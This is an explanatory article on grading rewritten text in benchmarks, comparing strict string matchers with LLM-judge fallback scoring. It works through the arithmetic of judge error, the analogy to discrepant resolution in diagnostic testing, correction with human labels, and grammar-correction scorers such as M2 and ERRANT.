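# Strict string matching and LLM-judge fallback in benchmarks that grade rewritten text

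## How a program and a language model grade a rewritten sentence

A revision benchmark tests how well a language model, a program that produces text, can edit a document on instruction. The model receives a text and a required change and returns a new version, and the benchmark checks whether everything that had to change did. A single published score can depend on hundreds or thousands of these checks, so software does most of the grading. This software includes strict matchers, which are fixed programs that compare strings of text and give credit by rule, and LLM judges, which are large language models asked whether the rewritten text is correct. Many benchmarks use fallback scoring, in which the matcher runs first and the judge receives only what the matcher rejected. The judge can greatly affect the score. On the hardest sentences in *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026), a test of edits to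 scientific manuscripts, the best model's success rate was 6.5% without the judge and 70.5% with it.

In an invented example, a survey report contains the phrase "1,200 households, a large sample". Someone corrects the number to 90 and asks a model to update the rest of the report to match. The description also has to change, because 90 households is not a large sample. The benchmark lists "90 households, a small sample" as the right answer, which is called the reference. The model writes "90 households, a sample of modest size". The phrase is one unit, meaning a piece of text that receives a single verdict. Most readers would accept the model's version, but whether it earns credit depends on the grader.

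### Strict matchers, from exact to tolerant

Exact match gives credit only when the two strings are identical. The household edit fails, and the reference would also fail if a full stop were added to it.

Normalised match first removes differences that carry no meaning. The usual method comes from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test with short answers. The scoring in *SQuAD* (2016) ignores punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) does the same and also converts everything to lower case and collapses repeated spaces. "90 Households: small sample." now passes, but the household edit still fails because normalisation doesn't change "modest" to "small". People don't score especially well under this rule either. When *SQuAD* scored one person's answers against those of others, only 77.0% matched, mostly because one person had included words that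 another had left out, such as "movement of the monsoon trough" for "monsoon trough".

An alias list replaces the single reference with a set of accepted wordings. Suppose the list for the new sample size holds only "small sample", and a unit passes if it contains an alias and no longer contains "large sample". Word order and surrounding text no longer matter, but the household edit still fails. Even with "sample of modest size" added to the list, an edit that says "a sample on the small side" would fail.

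This approach works better for names, because databases list aliases for names but not the ways of calling a sample small. *What's in a Name?* (Si, Zhao and Boyd-Graber, 2021) took aliases from Freebase and Wikipedia so that "Tim Cook" would count where the reference had only "Timothy Donald Cook". Exact-match scores rose by 4.8 points on TriviaQA, a quiz dataset in which 93% of the answers are named entities. They rose by 0.7 points on SQuAD and by only 1.5 on Natural Questions, even though the average number of accepted answers per question on Natural Questions went from 1.74 to about 13.

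Token overlap, the most tolerant of the common matchers, counts shared words. Precision is that count divided by the number of words in the model's text, and recall is the count divided by the number of words in the reference. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R). After normalisation, the household reference has four words (90, households, small, sample), the edit has six, and they share three, so precision is 3/6, recall is 3/4 and F1 is 0.60. The matcher also needs a threshold to turn F1 into a pass or fail. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, a study of questions about Indian financial regulation, Pall (2026) set the threshold for a related overlap ratio at 0.72 after inspecting 20 borderline cases.

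The table applies the four matchers to the household edit and to some alternatives.

| Rewritten phrase | Right? | Exact | Normalised | Alias list | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 households, a sample of modest size | yes | no credit | no credit | no credit | 0.60 |
| 90 Households: small sample. | yes | no credit | credit | credit | 1.00 |
| 90 households, which makes this a small sample | yes | no credit | no credit | credit | 0.73 |
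| 90 households, a large sample | no | no credit | no credit | no credit | 0.75 |
| 90 households, not a small sample | no | no credit | no credit | credit | 0.89 |

A grader can make two kinds of error. Missed credit, or a false negative, is a correct unit marked wrong, as in the first row. False credit, or a false positive, is a wrong unit marked right, as when the alias list passes "not a small sample" because it contains the words "small sample". Overlap does worse because it scores the two wrong phrases higher than the correct paraphrase, so any threshold low enough to accept "a sample of modest size" also accepts both wrong phrases.

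Real scoring shows the same inversion. In *MAGMA* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, "not compatible with Mac" gets an F1 of 0.857 against the reference "compatible with Mac", while "inexpensive" gets zero against "cheap". One stage of Pall's matcher grants credit when the reference and the answer contain the same set of numbers. This suits a question about a sum of money, but for the household phrase it would pass "90 households, a large sample". Learned similarity metrics don't automatically handle negation either. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (Anschütz, Lozano and Groh, 2023) includes a sentence that both paraphrases and negates its reference and still receives 0.67 from BLEURT-20, a widely used metric built on a language model.

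In *Tomayto, Tomahto. Beyond Token-level Answer Equivalence for Question Answering Evaluation* (Bulian et al., 2022), human raters compared SQuAD answers with references that they did not match exactly, and judged 55% of the pairs equivalent. Exact matching would have denied those answers credit. One of them gave a rise in sea level as "0.5–1.4 m" where the reference had "50–140 cm", and its F1 score was zero. These were short answers from older question-answering systems, so the percentage does not carry over to edited documents, where there is probably more room for rewording.

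### What an LLM judge receives and returns

An LLM judge works from a written prompt. For the household edit, the prompt would contain the old text, the new text, the reference and a rubric (instructions on what deserves credit). The judge returns a verdict, often with a reason. *MUDDLE* (Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, gives the judge the question, the reference and the model's answer. The judge returns a true-or-false verdict, a score between 0 and 1 for partial credit, and a one-sentence rationale. Only the true-or-false verdict counts toward the headline accuracy.

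Whether a judge accepts "modest" in place of "small" depends largely on its rubric, because the words are not perfect synonyms. The fallback prompt in *Multi-Step Tool-Calling over Korean Open Public APIs* (2026) accepts synonyms and paraphrases that preserve the meaning, so its judge would very likely pass the household edit. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (Lelièvre, Mackintosh and colleagues, 2026), which tests what models know about Kiswahili and English, instructs its judges to accept differences in capitalisation, hyphenation and spacing but never a synonym, so the edit fails under that rubric. The prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) includes the whole alias list, allows equivalent wordings and denies credit to "broader or narrower answers", so a judge could reasonably accept or reject "modest". Its scoring also counts an ambiguous or malformed verdict as incorrect, which lowers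 the score.

The judge's task also depends on whether it sees the reference. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) contains one judge prompt that includes the reference and another that leaves it out. A judge grading the household edit without the reference would have to decide whether 90 households count as few, while a judge that had it would only need to compare two phrases. Bulian and colleagues argue that checking an answer against a known correct one is much simpler than answering the question.

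An LLM judge can correctly grade some answers that word counting gets wrong. On seven hand-picked examples in *MAGMA*, the judge gave 0 to every factual error and 1 to every correct variant. *ListQA* (2026), a benchmark of list-style answers, describes a judge that accepts "title game" for "championship game" and withholds credit for a wrong year that overlap scoring accepts. These examples show that a judge can handle such cases, but not how often it makes mistakes.

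### Strict, judge-only and fallback scores

With two graders, a benchmark can publish three scores from the same outputs. The strict score is the share of units that the matcher credits. The judge-only score is the share that the judge credits when it grades every unit. The fallback score is the share that either grader credits when the judge grades only the units the matcher rejects.

If the matcher is the alias list and the rubric allows paraphrase, "a sample of modest size" gets no credit under strict scoring and full credit under fallback and judge-only scoring. The alias list mistakenly accepts "Not a small sample", so that phrase gets credit under both strict and fallback scoring, since fallback scoring never sends it to the judge. The judge can correct the mistake only under judge-only scoring.

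Write m for the matcher's verdict on a unit and j for the judge's, with 1 for credit and 0 for none. The fallback verdict is then

m + (1 − m) × j,

which equals 1 whenever m or j equals 1. Fallback scoring is therefore "matcher or judge". The second term is never negative, and it equals 1 exactly when the matcher rejects a unit and the judge credits it. Such a unit is a rescue. Over a whole benchmark, the fallback score is the strict score plus the share of rescues, so adding the judge can raise a score and can never lower it. Pall, whose term for the combination is "strict-OR-judge", makes the same point.

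The rule holds only if the strict score counts rejected units as wrong. Lelièvre and colleagues used a fallback judge for multiple-choice answers that their pattern matcher could not parse, and they left those answers out of the total until the judge had graded them. One small model, Qwen3-1.7B, got 52 of 97 parsed answers right in English, or 53.6%. The judge then graded the other 40 and marked 15 correct, which lowered the score to 67 out of 137, or 48.9%. If the 40 had counted as wrong from the start, the strict score would have been 38.0% and the judge would have raised it.

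Some benchmarks combine their graders in other ways. *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in regulated settings, requires both the rule check and the judge to pass an answer, so the judge can only turn a pass into a fail. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) first applies rules and then a language model that can assign only passing outcomes, as in fallback scoring, but people decide the remaining cases.

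Cost is one reason to keep a matcher when a judge is available. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) skips the judge when an answer to a search question is an exact match. If a matcher settles 800 of 1,000 units, only the other 200 require paid judge calls.

A string matcher also returns the same verdict every time, while a judge may not. For this reason, *ENGRAM* (2025), another paper on memory for AI agents, runs each evaluation three times and reports the average and spread. *Evaluating Small Open LLMs for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a test–retest reliability of 0.69 for its judge, where 1 means perfect repetition, and calls this only moderate.

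A matcher is also easier to audit, because anyone can read its rule and trace a verdict back to it. The machine-learning educator Raschka calls automated checks "reproducible, inexpensive, and easy to audit" but brittle when a correct answer can be worded in different ways, which is the reason to add a judge. He advises keeping the two scores separate. Lelièvre and colleagues make that possible by recording which method produced each verdict. During development, the judges' written justifications also helped expose valid answers missing from the accepted list.

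### Measuring a grader's errors

Measuring a grader requires an independent set of correct verdicts. Suppose a careful reader checks 100 rewritten phrases and finds 60 right and 40 wrong. The matcher credits 32 phrases, of which 30 are right. That leaves 30 cases of missed credit and two of false credit. Precision and recall are calculated here over phrases rather than words. Precision is the share of credited phrases that deserve credit, 30 out of 32, or 94%. Recall is the share of deserving phrases that get credit, 30 out of 60, or 50%. The strict score is 32%, while the true success rate is 60%. Precision does not reflect this gap because it leaves out the right phrases that the matcher rejected.

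Often nobody has a settled set of right verdicts, and researchers measure how far two graders agree. Raw agreement flatters them, because two graders who hand out credit freely will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds chance, with 0 for chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. If a reader and a judge each credit 60 of 100 phrases and agree on 88, chance alone would make them agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the phrases, so kappa is (0.88 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.75. If each instead credits 95 phrases and they agree on 92, raw agreement is higher, but chance agreement rises to 90.5% and kappa drops to 0.16. A high kappa doesn't show that the judgments are correct, because two judges can agree by both wrongly passing "not a small sample".

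Correcting for chance can change how agreement rates compare. For English short answers, Lelièvre and colleagues report that pairs of judges agreed on 92.8% to 96.4% of verdicts, with kappas between 0.773 and 0.897. In *Retrieved but Not Read*, a blind second round of human labelling matched the first on 28 of 31 items, or 90%. Kappa is still 0.848, because chance would have produced a match on only about 36% of the items.

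## The arithmetic of a judge that can only add credit

A fallback judge raises a score by accepting both correct edits that the matcher missed and wrong edits. The published total does not separate the two. A short calculation shows how their proportions depend on the quality of the system, and how much of a score would be undeserved if the judge were too lenient.

Let p be the true success rate, the share of units that the model got right. Let m be the share of those right units that the matcher credits. (In the unit-by-unit formula earlier, m was a single verdict; from here on it is a share.) Let s be the share of right units that the judge credits after the matcher has rejected them, and f the share of wrong units that the judge credits. Suppose for now that the matcher never credits a wrong unit. Then

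strict score = pm

fallback score = p[m + (1 − m)s] + (1 − p)f.

The expression in square brackets is the share of correct units that receive credit from either grader. The last term is false credit. Since s and f describe only the units that reach the judge, the formula holds even if both graders tend to make errors on the same sentences.

Real matchers do grant some false credit, as the alias list did with "not a small sample". Write g for the share of wrong units that the matcher credits, and let f apply to the wrong units it rejects. The scores become

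strict score = pm + (1 − p)g

fallback score = p[m + (1 − m)s] + (1 − p)[g + (1 − g)f].

With g at 5% and f at 10%, 14.5% of wrong units get credit. Medicine has the same rule. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015), in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derived the error rates of a standard that counts a patient as ill if at least one of several tests is positive. Under this rule, each added test can produce new false positives as well as catch more cases, although imperfect tests are usually combined in the expectation that together they will be more accurate than any one alone.

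### Why the same judge flatters weak systems more

Two hypothetical systems each edit 2,000 units. One gets 70% right and the other 20%. For both, the matcher credits half of the right units and none of the wrong ones, and the judge credits 95% of the right units it receives and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Strong system (p = 0.7) | Weak system (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Right units | 1,400 | 400 |
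| Right units the matcher credits | 700 | 200 |
| Right units the judge rescues | 665 | 190 |
| Wrong units the judge rescues | 60 | 160 |
| Strict score | 35% | 10% |
| Fallback score | 71% | 27.5% |
| Share of rescues that are right | 92% | 54% |

The judge accepts a tenth of the wrong units it receives from each system, but it receives 1,600 from the weak system and 600 from the strong one. The weak system also has fewer correct units left for the judge to accept, so nearly half of the units the judge accepts from it are wrong. The weak system's fallback score is 7.5 points above its true score, while the strong system's is about one point above.

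Subtracting p from the fallback score gives the error directly:

fallback score − p = (1 − p)f − p(1 − m)(1 − s).

False credit raises the score and missed credit lowers it. With the numbers in the table, the two cancel when p is 80%. The fallback score is slightly too low above that point and too high below it, and a system that gets nothing right still scores 10%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues derive the same pattern for a judge that grades every answer in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). If that judge accepts 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones, its raw score is too high when true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

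Fallback scoring also shrinks the differences between systems. The two systems in the table have a true gap of 50 points, which falls to about 44 under fallback scoring. The spread among Pall's twelve models shrank much more, from 14.5 points under strict matching to 7.6 when the judge ruled alone and 3.9 when either grader could give credit. An accurate judge would also bring the scores together if the models were about equally good and differed mainly in how closely they followed the reference wording, so this pattern doesn't prove that the judge was too generous.

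Wording alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A gets 70% of units right but often departs from the expected wording, so the matcher credits only 40% of its right units. System B gets 60% right and stays closer to the expected wording, so the matcher credits 60% of its right units. Strict scoring gives A 28% and B 36%, which ranks B higher even though A gets more units right.

Adding the judge from the earlier example changes the scores to 70.9% for A and 62.8% for B. To put A ahead with f at 10% for both systems, the judge only has to recognise more than half of the right units that the matcher rejected. But the corrected ranking depends on the judge treating both systems similarly. If it credited 31% of B's wrong units and still only 10% of A's, B would score 71.2% and take the lead again.

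### How far judge error could move the EditPropBench score

The same formula can be used to estimate the true rate from a published score. The hard sentences in EditPropBench contain 461 units in total. For the best model, the matcher credited 30 units and rejected 431. The judge then credited 295 of the rejected units, raising the score from 6.5% to 70.5%. Kruthof describes the 295 as paraphrases that "a careful reader would credit". Suppose instead that some of them were wrong.

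If C of the 431 rejected units were really right, the judge's credits should number sC + f(431 − C). Setting this equal to 295 and solving gives

C = (295 − 431f) / (s − f),

and the corrected score is (30 + C)/461.

| Share of wrong units credited (f) | Corrected score if s = 1 | Corrected score if s = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| 0.10 | 67.2% | 70.8% |
| 0.30 | 57.9% | 61.8% |

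Correcting for a false-credit rate of 10% lowers the score by about three points at most. That is less than the uncertainty from the choice of manuscripts. Kruthof's 95% interval for the model's lead over a find-and-replace program, which scored zero, runs from 63.3 to 77.5 points. If the judge also misses 5% of the right units it sees, the two errors nearly cancel. If it misses none (s = 1), the false-credit rate f would have to reach 41% before the true score fell below one half.

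So most of the increase from 6.5% to 70.5% would remain even if the judge were fairly lenient. The judge's actual leniency is unknown because the table assumes values for f. A judge that ignored the text and credited 68% of units at random would also have produced about 295 rescues, so such a judge could not be detected from the count alone.

Kruthof reports a 64-item pilot in which the judge agreed with an independent human rater on hard sentences with a kappa of 0.871 and a lower confidence bound of 0.709. Kappa reflects both false credit and missed credit, so estimating f from it requires assumptions. If half of the pilot's hard units deserved credit and, pessimistically, every disagreement was false credit, kappa would equal 1 − f exactly. f would then be 13% at the estimated kappa and 29% at the lower bound, which is close to the bottom row of the table. That makes 58% a reasonable pessimistic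 figure, though it rests on a small pilot with one rater and on an assumed balance of right and wrong units.

The find-and-replace program's score of zero doesn't show that the judge is strict, because the program left the hard sentences unchanged and a judge can easily mark an unchanged sentence wrong. A sentence that the model rewrote but still got wrong is a harder test for the judge.

Error rates measured on other tasks are a poor substitute for rates measured on the benchmark itself. EditPropBench used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its judge, and *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports kappas of 0.484, 0.782 and 0.871 for that model on three judge benchmarks.

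### A warning from diagnostic testing

Fallback scoring closely resembles a method in medicine called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. Laboratories use it to evaluate a new test for a disease when they have only an older, imperfect test to compare it with. The laboratory runs both tests on everyone. Where the two disagree, it runs a third test, the resolver, and changes the older test's result if the resolver contradicts it. Where they agree, it assumes that both are right.

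In the 1990s, statisticians began publishing criticisms of discrepant resolution in medical journals. One of them, Alula Hadgu, later worked on the "at least one" rule with Schiller and colleagues. In 2007 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against discrepant resolution in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, and singled it out in the notice announcing the guidance.

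The guidance gives an example with 220 people. The new and old tests agree on 211 of them, or 95.9%. A resolver test, which the example treats as always correct, matches the new test on eight of the other nine. After the laboratory revises its table, the agreement is 219 out of 220, or 99.5%, and the new test appears to detect 45 of 46 ill people. In fact 51 people are ill and the new test detects 44 of them, or 86.3%. Both tests missed six ill people and wrongly gave one healthy person a positive result, and nobody retested those seven because the two tests agreed.

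The revised agreement can only go up, because retesting can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. FDA notes that flipping a coin instead of running the resolver would also raise it. Replacing EditPropBench's judge with a coin flip would have credited about half of the 431 rejected units and raised the score from 6.5% to about 53%. A higher score after adding a judge is therefore not evidence that the judge is accurate.

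Fallback scoring is a one-sided version of this procedure. The model submits every edit as correct, so it can disagree with the matcher only when the matcher rejects an edit. The judge rechecks only those rejections, so any edit the matcher wrongly credits stays credited. In one respect this is safer than the medical example, where the damage came from errors that the two tests shared. A strict matcher that rarely credits a wrong edit shares few errors with the model.

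An LLM judge is a weaker resolver than the one in FDA's example, which is the best available method. FDA warns that results from a lesser resolver provide "little or no useable information" about the new test. For an unbiased estimate, FDA requires a resolver that can serve as the reference standard, and retesting of at least some of the cases where the first two tests agreed. A later systematic review, *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, also says discrepant analysis is typically not recommended because it gives biased estimates.

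### Correcting a score with human labels

People can supply the missing reference standard for a sample of units. Once they have graded some of the units that the judge graded, a benchmark can estimate s and f and undo the judge's errors. The classic formula is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and comes from disease screening:

true share = (judge's share − f) / (s − f).

This is the calculation behind the EditPropBench table, applied to the 431 rejected units with measured values in place of assumed ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that the calculation works only if the judge is better than random guessing. If the judge credits wrong units as often as right ones, the denominator is zero.

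Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating s and f separately. It takes the share of units that the judge credited and subtracts the average difference between the judge's score and the human score (judge minus human) on the labelled sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare the two methods and prove that prediction-powered inference has the smaller variance in large samples, provided that the units people label are chosen at random.

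An example with invented labels shows the difference. Suppose a person grades 100 of EditPropBench's 431 rejected units, drawn at random, and finds 62 right and 38 wrong. The judge credited 60 of the right ones and eight of the wrong ones, so s is about 97% and f is about 21%. Its credit rate on the sample is therefore 68%, six points too high. It credited 227 of the remaining 331 units, or 68.6%.

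| Method | Estimated share of rejected units that are right | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 68.6% | ±5.0 points |
| The 100 human labels alone | 62.0% | ±9.5 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 62.8% | ±9.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 62.6% | ±7.9 points |

Prediction-powered inference gives an overall score of about 65% once the 30 matcher credits are added back. The judge alone has the narrowest margin even though its estimate is the furthest off, because the margin reflects only the number of units, not the judge's mistakes.

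The margin for the Rogan–Gladen estimate has to include three sources of uncertainty. Let r be the judge's share of credit on n units, c the corrected share, and n₁ and n₀ the numbers of right and wrong units that people labelled. The variance is then approximately

[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − c)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + c² s(1 − s)/n₁] / (s − f)².

The first term shrinks as the judge grades more units, while the other two shrink only as people label more. All three are divided by (s − f)², so they grow quickly as the judge gets worse. The 95% interval is c ± 1.96 times the square root of the variance, with a small adjustment that Lee and colleagues add for small samples. In their simulations, with 1,000 judged answers and 200 labelled ones, the adjusted intervals contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time. Ordinary intervals around the raw judge score almost never did, except at a few values where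 the raw score was nearly right.

A usefully precise estimate takes a fair number of labels. Lee and colleagues need about 200 labels to get an interval less than ten points wide, even with unlimited judged answers, when the judge accepts 90% of right answers, rejects 70% of wrong ones, and credits 30% of answers overall. On Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better of two chatbot replies, their intervals for six models were 18 to 27 points wide.

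Sometimes the judge adds nothing, as in the invented example, where the Rogan–Gladen estimate is slightly less precise than one from the 100 human labels alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that a judge equally accurate on right and wrong answers must be more than about 85% accurate before the corrected estimate can beat direct use of the same labels. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena met the conditions for the correction to help, although GPT-4.1-mini did on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of chatbot replies.

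### When one system's labels are reused for another

Prediction-powered inference works badly when a benchmark's maintainers label one system's edits and apply the correction to every system, which will be tempting with a dozen systems because labelling is expensive. It fails for the same reason that the judge inflates weak systems' scores more. In the worked example with 2,000 units, the judge credits 725 of the strong system's 1,300 rejected units when 700 are right, an excess of 1.9 percentage points. For the weak system, it credits 350 of 1,800 when 200 are right, an excess of 8.3 points. Subtracting the strong system's 1.9 points from the 19.4% of the weak system's rejected units that the judge credits gives 17.5%, but only 11.1% are right.

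The Rogan–Gladen estimate is exactly right in this case, because s and f are the same for both systems. Lee and colleagues make this their main argument for it. When they held true accuracy at 50% in the test data and varied it from 25% to 75% in the labelled data, their estimate was the only one of the five they compared that stayed unbiased.

However, s and f may differ between systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that any such difference produces a bias proportional to 1/J. Here J is Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, or s − f in the present notation. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, so a poorer judge magnifies the bias.

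Fiedler's real example compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the MMLU-Pro benchmark. On the biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.094 for Gemma's answers and 0.382 for Qwen's, and a stronger judge showed a similar gap. Correcting both models' biology scores with one shared set of labels produced a confidently negative difference, although the true difference was positive. In simulations with a large enough mismatch, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

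Fiedler advises estimating J separately for each system, with an interval, and checking whether the difference between systems could be zero before sharing labels. This requires labels from every system, so sharing saves less labeling. The check seems especially important for fallback scoring, because the judge scores only what the matcher rejected, and a system with unusual wording sends it a different mix of edits.

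### Which units people should label

After fallback scoring, every unit belongs to one of three groups. For EditPropBench's best model, the matcher credited 30 units, the judge rescued 295, and both graders rejected 136. If a, b and c are now the shares of each group that are truly right, the true score is

(30a + 295b + 136c) / 461.

All three groups need labels because each can contain a different kind of error. Checking only the rescues gives b, the share of rescues that deserve credit. That check can only lower the score, and it misses correct edits that both graders rejected. If 10% of the 136 double rejections were right, the true score would be about three points higher than the score corrected from the rescues alone.

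A sample of the whole rejected pool covers both the rescues and the double rejections, so it is enough to estimate s and f, but not a. In EditPropBench this hardly matters, because the matcher credited so few hard units. But on a benchmark where the matcher credits 800 of 1,000 units, if 5% of those credits are wrong, 40 units have credit they shouldn't. These units never go to the judge, so no correction based on its verdicts can remove them. FDA's requirement to retest some cases where the first two tests agreed addresses the same problem.

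The groups don't need equal numbers of labels. If the matcher has credited only 30 units, a person can read them all. A random sample is enough for each larger group. Each group's result should be weighted by its size, because 50 labels from 30-odd per cent of the units and 50 from the remainder do not form a fair sample of the whole. Hand-picked difficult cases are useful for improving a judge's prompt but give the wrong error rates. FDA also advises building a reference standard independently of the new test's results, which for a benchmark means that the human graders should not see the judge's verdicts.

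Official guidance on AI evaluation has begun to recommend this kind of checking. In January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft on automated benchmarks, NIST AI 800-2, and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the draft and is more specific about judges. The network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The document tells evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and suggests several judges or rubrics, measures of agreement and prediction-powered inference as further safeguards. It also recommends keeping the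 judge's logs, which a fallback benchmark needs anyway to sort its units into the three groups. A sample that represents only the units the judge graded would technically follow the validation advice, but it would contain none of the units that the matcher credited.

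## Expert re-grading of grammar corrections that differ from the reference

Grammatical error correction systems take a language learner's sentence and return a corrected version, which a scorer compares with a correction that a person wrote in advance. Most sentences have many good corrections, but a test set usually holds only one or two of them, so the scorer can reject good ones. Researchers have dealt with this problem for more than a decade. To measure its effect, several groups have had people or language models judge the edits that a scorer rejected. A benchmark with an LLM-judge fallback needs the same kind of labels.

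### How M2 and ERRANT count edits

Grammar scorers find the edits that turn the learner's sentence into the system's version and look for each one in a recorded list, rather than comparing whole sentences. *Better Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Dahlmeier and Ng, 2012) introduced M2 (short for MaxMatch), which became the standard scorer. In M2, an edit has a start position, an end position and a replacement text. It earns credit only if both positions match a recorded edit and the replacement is one of the wordings listed for that edit.

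A program can often divide a change into edits in more than one way. If a system turns "feeds word into" into "feeds a word into", it has either inserted "a" or replaced "word" with "a word". An earlier scorer extracted the insertion, but the reference listed only the replacement, so the scorer marked a perfect correction wrong. M2 searches the possible divisions and keeps the one that matches the most reference edits. For one system in a 2011 competition, this raised the number of valid edits from 141 to 155. M2 still doesn't credit a correction that uses different words from the reference.

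ERRANT, a later tool, also extracts edits from a pair of sentences. It then labels each edit by type, such as preposition or noun number, so researchers can see which kinds of errors a system fixes (Rozovskaya and Roth, 2021, *How Good (really) are Grammatical Error Correction Systems?*).

Papers that use either scorer usually report F0.5, a variant of F1 that here counts matching edits instead of shared words:

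F0.5 = 1.25PR / (0.25P + R).

The formula weights precision twice as heavily as recall, on the view that a tool for learners should above all avoid wrong corrections.

In an example from Rozovskaya and Roth, a learner wrote that "the settings are very reallistic and the actors had a great performance". The reference fixes the spelling and changes "had" to "gave". One system fixes the spelling and ends with "the actors performed very well". If the rewritten phrase counts as one edit, the system and the reference each have two edits and share one, so precision, recall and F0.5 are all 0.50. An annotator who reviewed the output found nothing to change, so it should have scored 1.00. Precision falls because the valid rewrite counts as a wrong edit, and recall falls because the change to "gave" counts as missed.

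### Why more references help only up to a point

The obvious remedy is to record more corrections. For *How Far are We from Fully Automatic High Quality Grammatical Error Correction?*, Bryant and Ng (2015) had ten native speakers of British English each correct the same 50 essays by students at the National University of Singapore. One annotator made 5,560 edits and another made 2,391. The annotators produced ten different versions of a sentence that began "To put it in the nutshell", including "In a nutshell", "In summary" and one that left the phrase unchanged.

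Bryant and Ng then scored people and systems against corrections from different numbers of annotators. M2 compares each sentence with every available correction and keeps the best result. For the human row, they scored each annotator against the others.

| References per sentence | 1 | 2 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human F0.5 | 45.9 | 56.7 | 67.3 | 72.6 |
| Best system F0.5 | 28.2 | 37.8 | 48.2 | 53.5 |

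The system's score nearly doubled although its output stayed the same. The gains shrink quickly, though, with a second reference adding about 11 points to the human score and the ninth adding only one. Because even people did not score near 100, Bryant and Ng proposed dividing a system's score by the human score, which puts the best system at 74% of human performance.

Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, explained why references miss many valid corrections. They gathered corrections from crowd workers for 52 sentences of at most 15 words, then used a statistical method to extrapolate to the total number of corrections, which averaged an estimated 1,351 per sentence. Some of the rarest corrections were bad, but other workers who checked them accepted even the rarest kind 78% of the time.

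How often annotators choose each valid correction matters more than how many valid corrections exist. On average, fewer than nine corrections per sentence had at least a 1% chance of coming from a given annotator, and together they covered 58% of what annotators would write. Hundreds of rare wordings made up the rest. Even with 20 references, a perfect corrector that chose among valid corrections as people do would match one only about half the time. With the usual two references, its F0.5 would be 0.42.

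Two real systems scored higher than this hypothetical perfect one by making few changes, mostly where only a few corrections are possible, as with articles or plural endings. Dividing by the human score can't correct for this, because missing references lower some systems' scores more than others.

Choshen and Abend also show how such a test can lead a system to leave errors alone. Suppose a system estimates a 70% chance that a phrase is wrong and has a 60% chance of producing a valid correction, which would appear among the references 40% of the time. Correcting the phrase earns credit with probability 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%. Leaving it alone earns credit with probability 30%, the chance that nothing was wrong. If the references included every valid correction, correcting the phrase would earn credit with probability 60%, making it the better choice.

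The problem gets worse as the task allows more freedom. Choshen and Abend repeated the study with 2,500 simplifications of 47 sentences. The wordings with at least a 1% chance of appearing covered only 14% of what people wrote, compared with 58% for grammar corrections. Editing a long document is probably more like simplifying a sentence than correcting a plural.

### Building the reference from the system's output

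Rozovskaya and Roth gave annotators the system's output instead of searching for more references, and asked them to fix only what was still wrong. The corrected text, which they call the closest gold, keeps every acceptable choice the system made. They did this for 100 sentences from each of four datasets, two English and two Russian. Because a system can rank several candidate corrections, they also checked those it ranked second, fifth and tenth.

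| Dataset | Top candidate, ordinary reference | Top candidate, closest gold | Tenth candidate, ordinary reference | Tenth candidate, closest gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-14 (English) | 55.9 | 73.0 | 37.6 | 71.4 |
| BEA (English) | 58.4 | 77.8 | 34.9 | 71.3 |
| RULEC (Russian) | 50.5 | 67.1 | 23.4 | 55.0 |
| Lang-8 (Russian) | 46.7 | 51.8 | 27.3 | 48.1 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 20 to 40 points, and other papers repeat that range. The range fits the lower-ranked candidates fairly well, since they gained roughly 19 to 36 points. The top candidates, which a user would see, gained between 5 and 19 points.

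On BEA, the top candidates contained 125 edits, of which 84 matched the ordinary reference and 114 matched the closest gold. So about 30 of the 41 edits that didn't match the ordinary reference, or 73%, deserved credit. The same calculation gives 59% on CoNLL-14, 62% on RULEC and only 21% on Lang-8. The rate of mistaken rejections therefore varies too much across datasets to apply a single figure to every benchmark.

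Re-grading also changed the order of the candidates. BEA's top candidate beat the second by ten points against the ordinary reference, but the second led 82.5 to 77.8 against the closest gold. The second candidate contained more vocabulary changes, which an ordinary reference is less likely to include.

These scores may be somewhat generous. Only one annotator corrected each dataset, and a person who starts from a system's sentence may accept phrases they would have changed in a fresh reading. The annotators were also told to make as few changes as possible, which makes this more likely.

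### What two judges and two people credited

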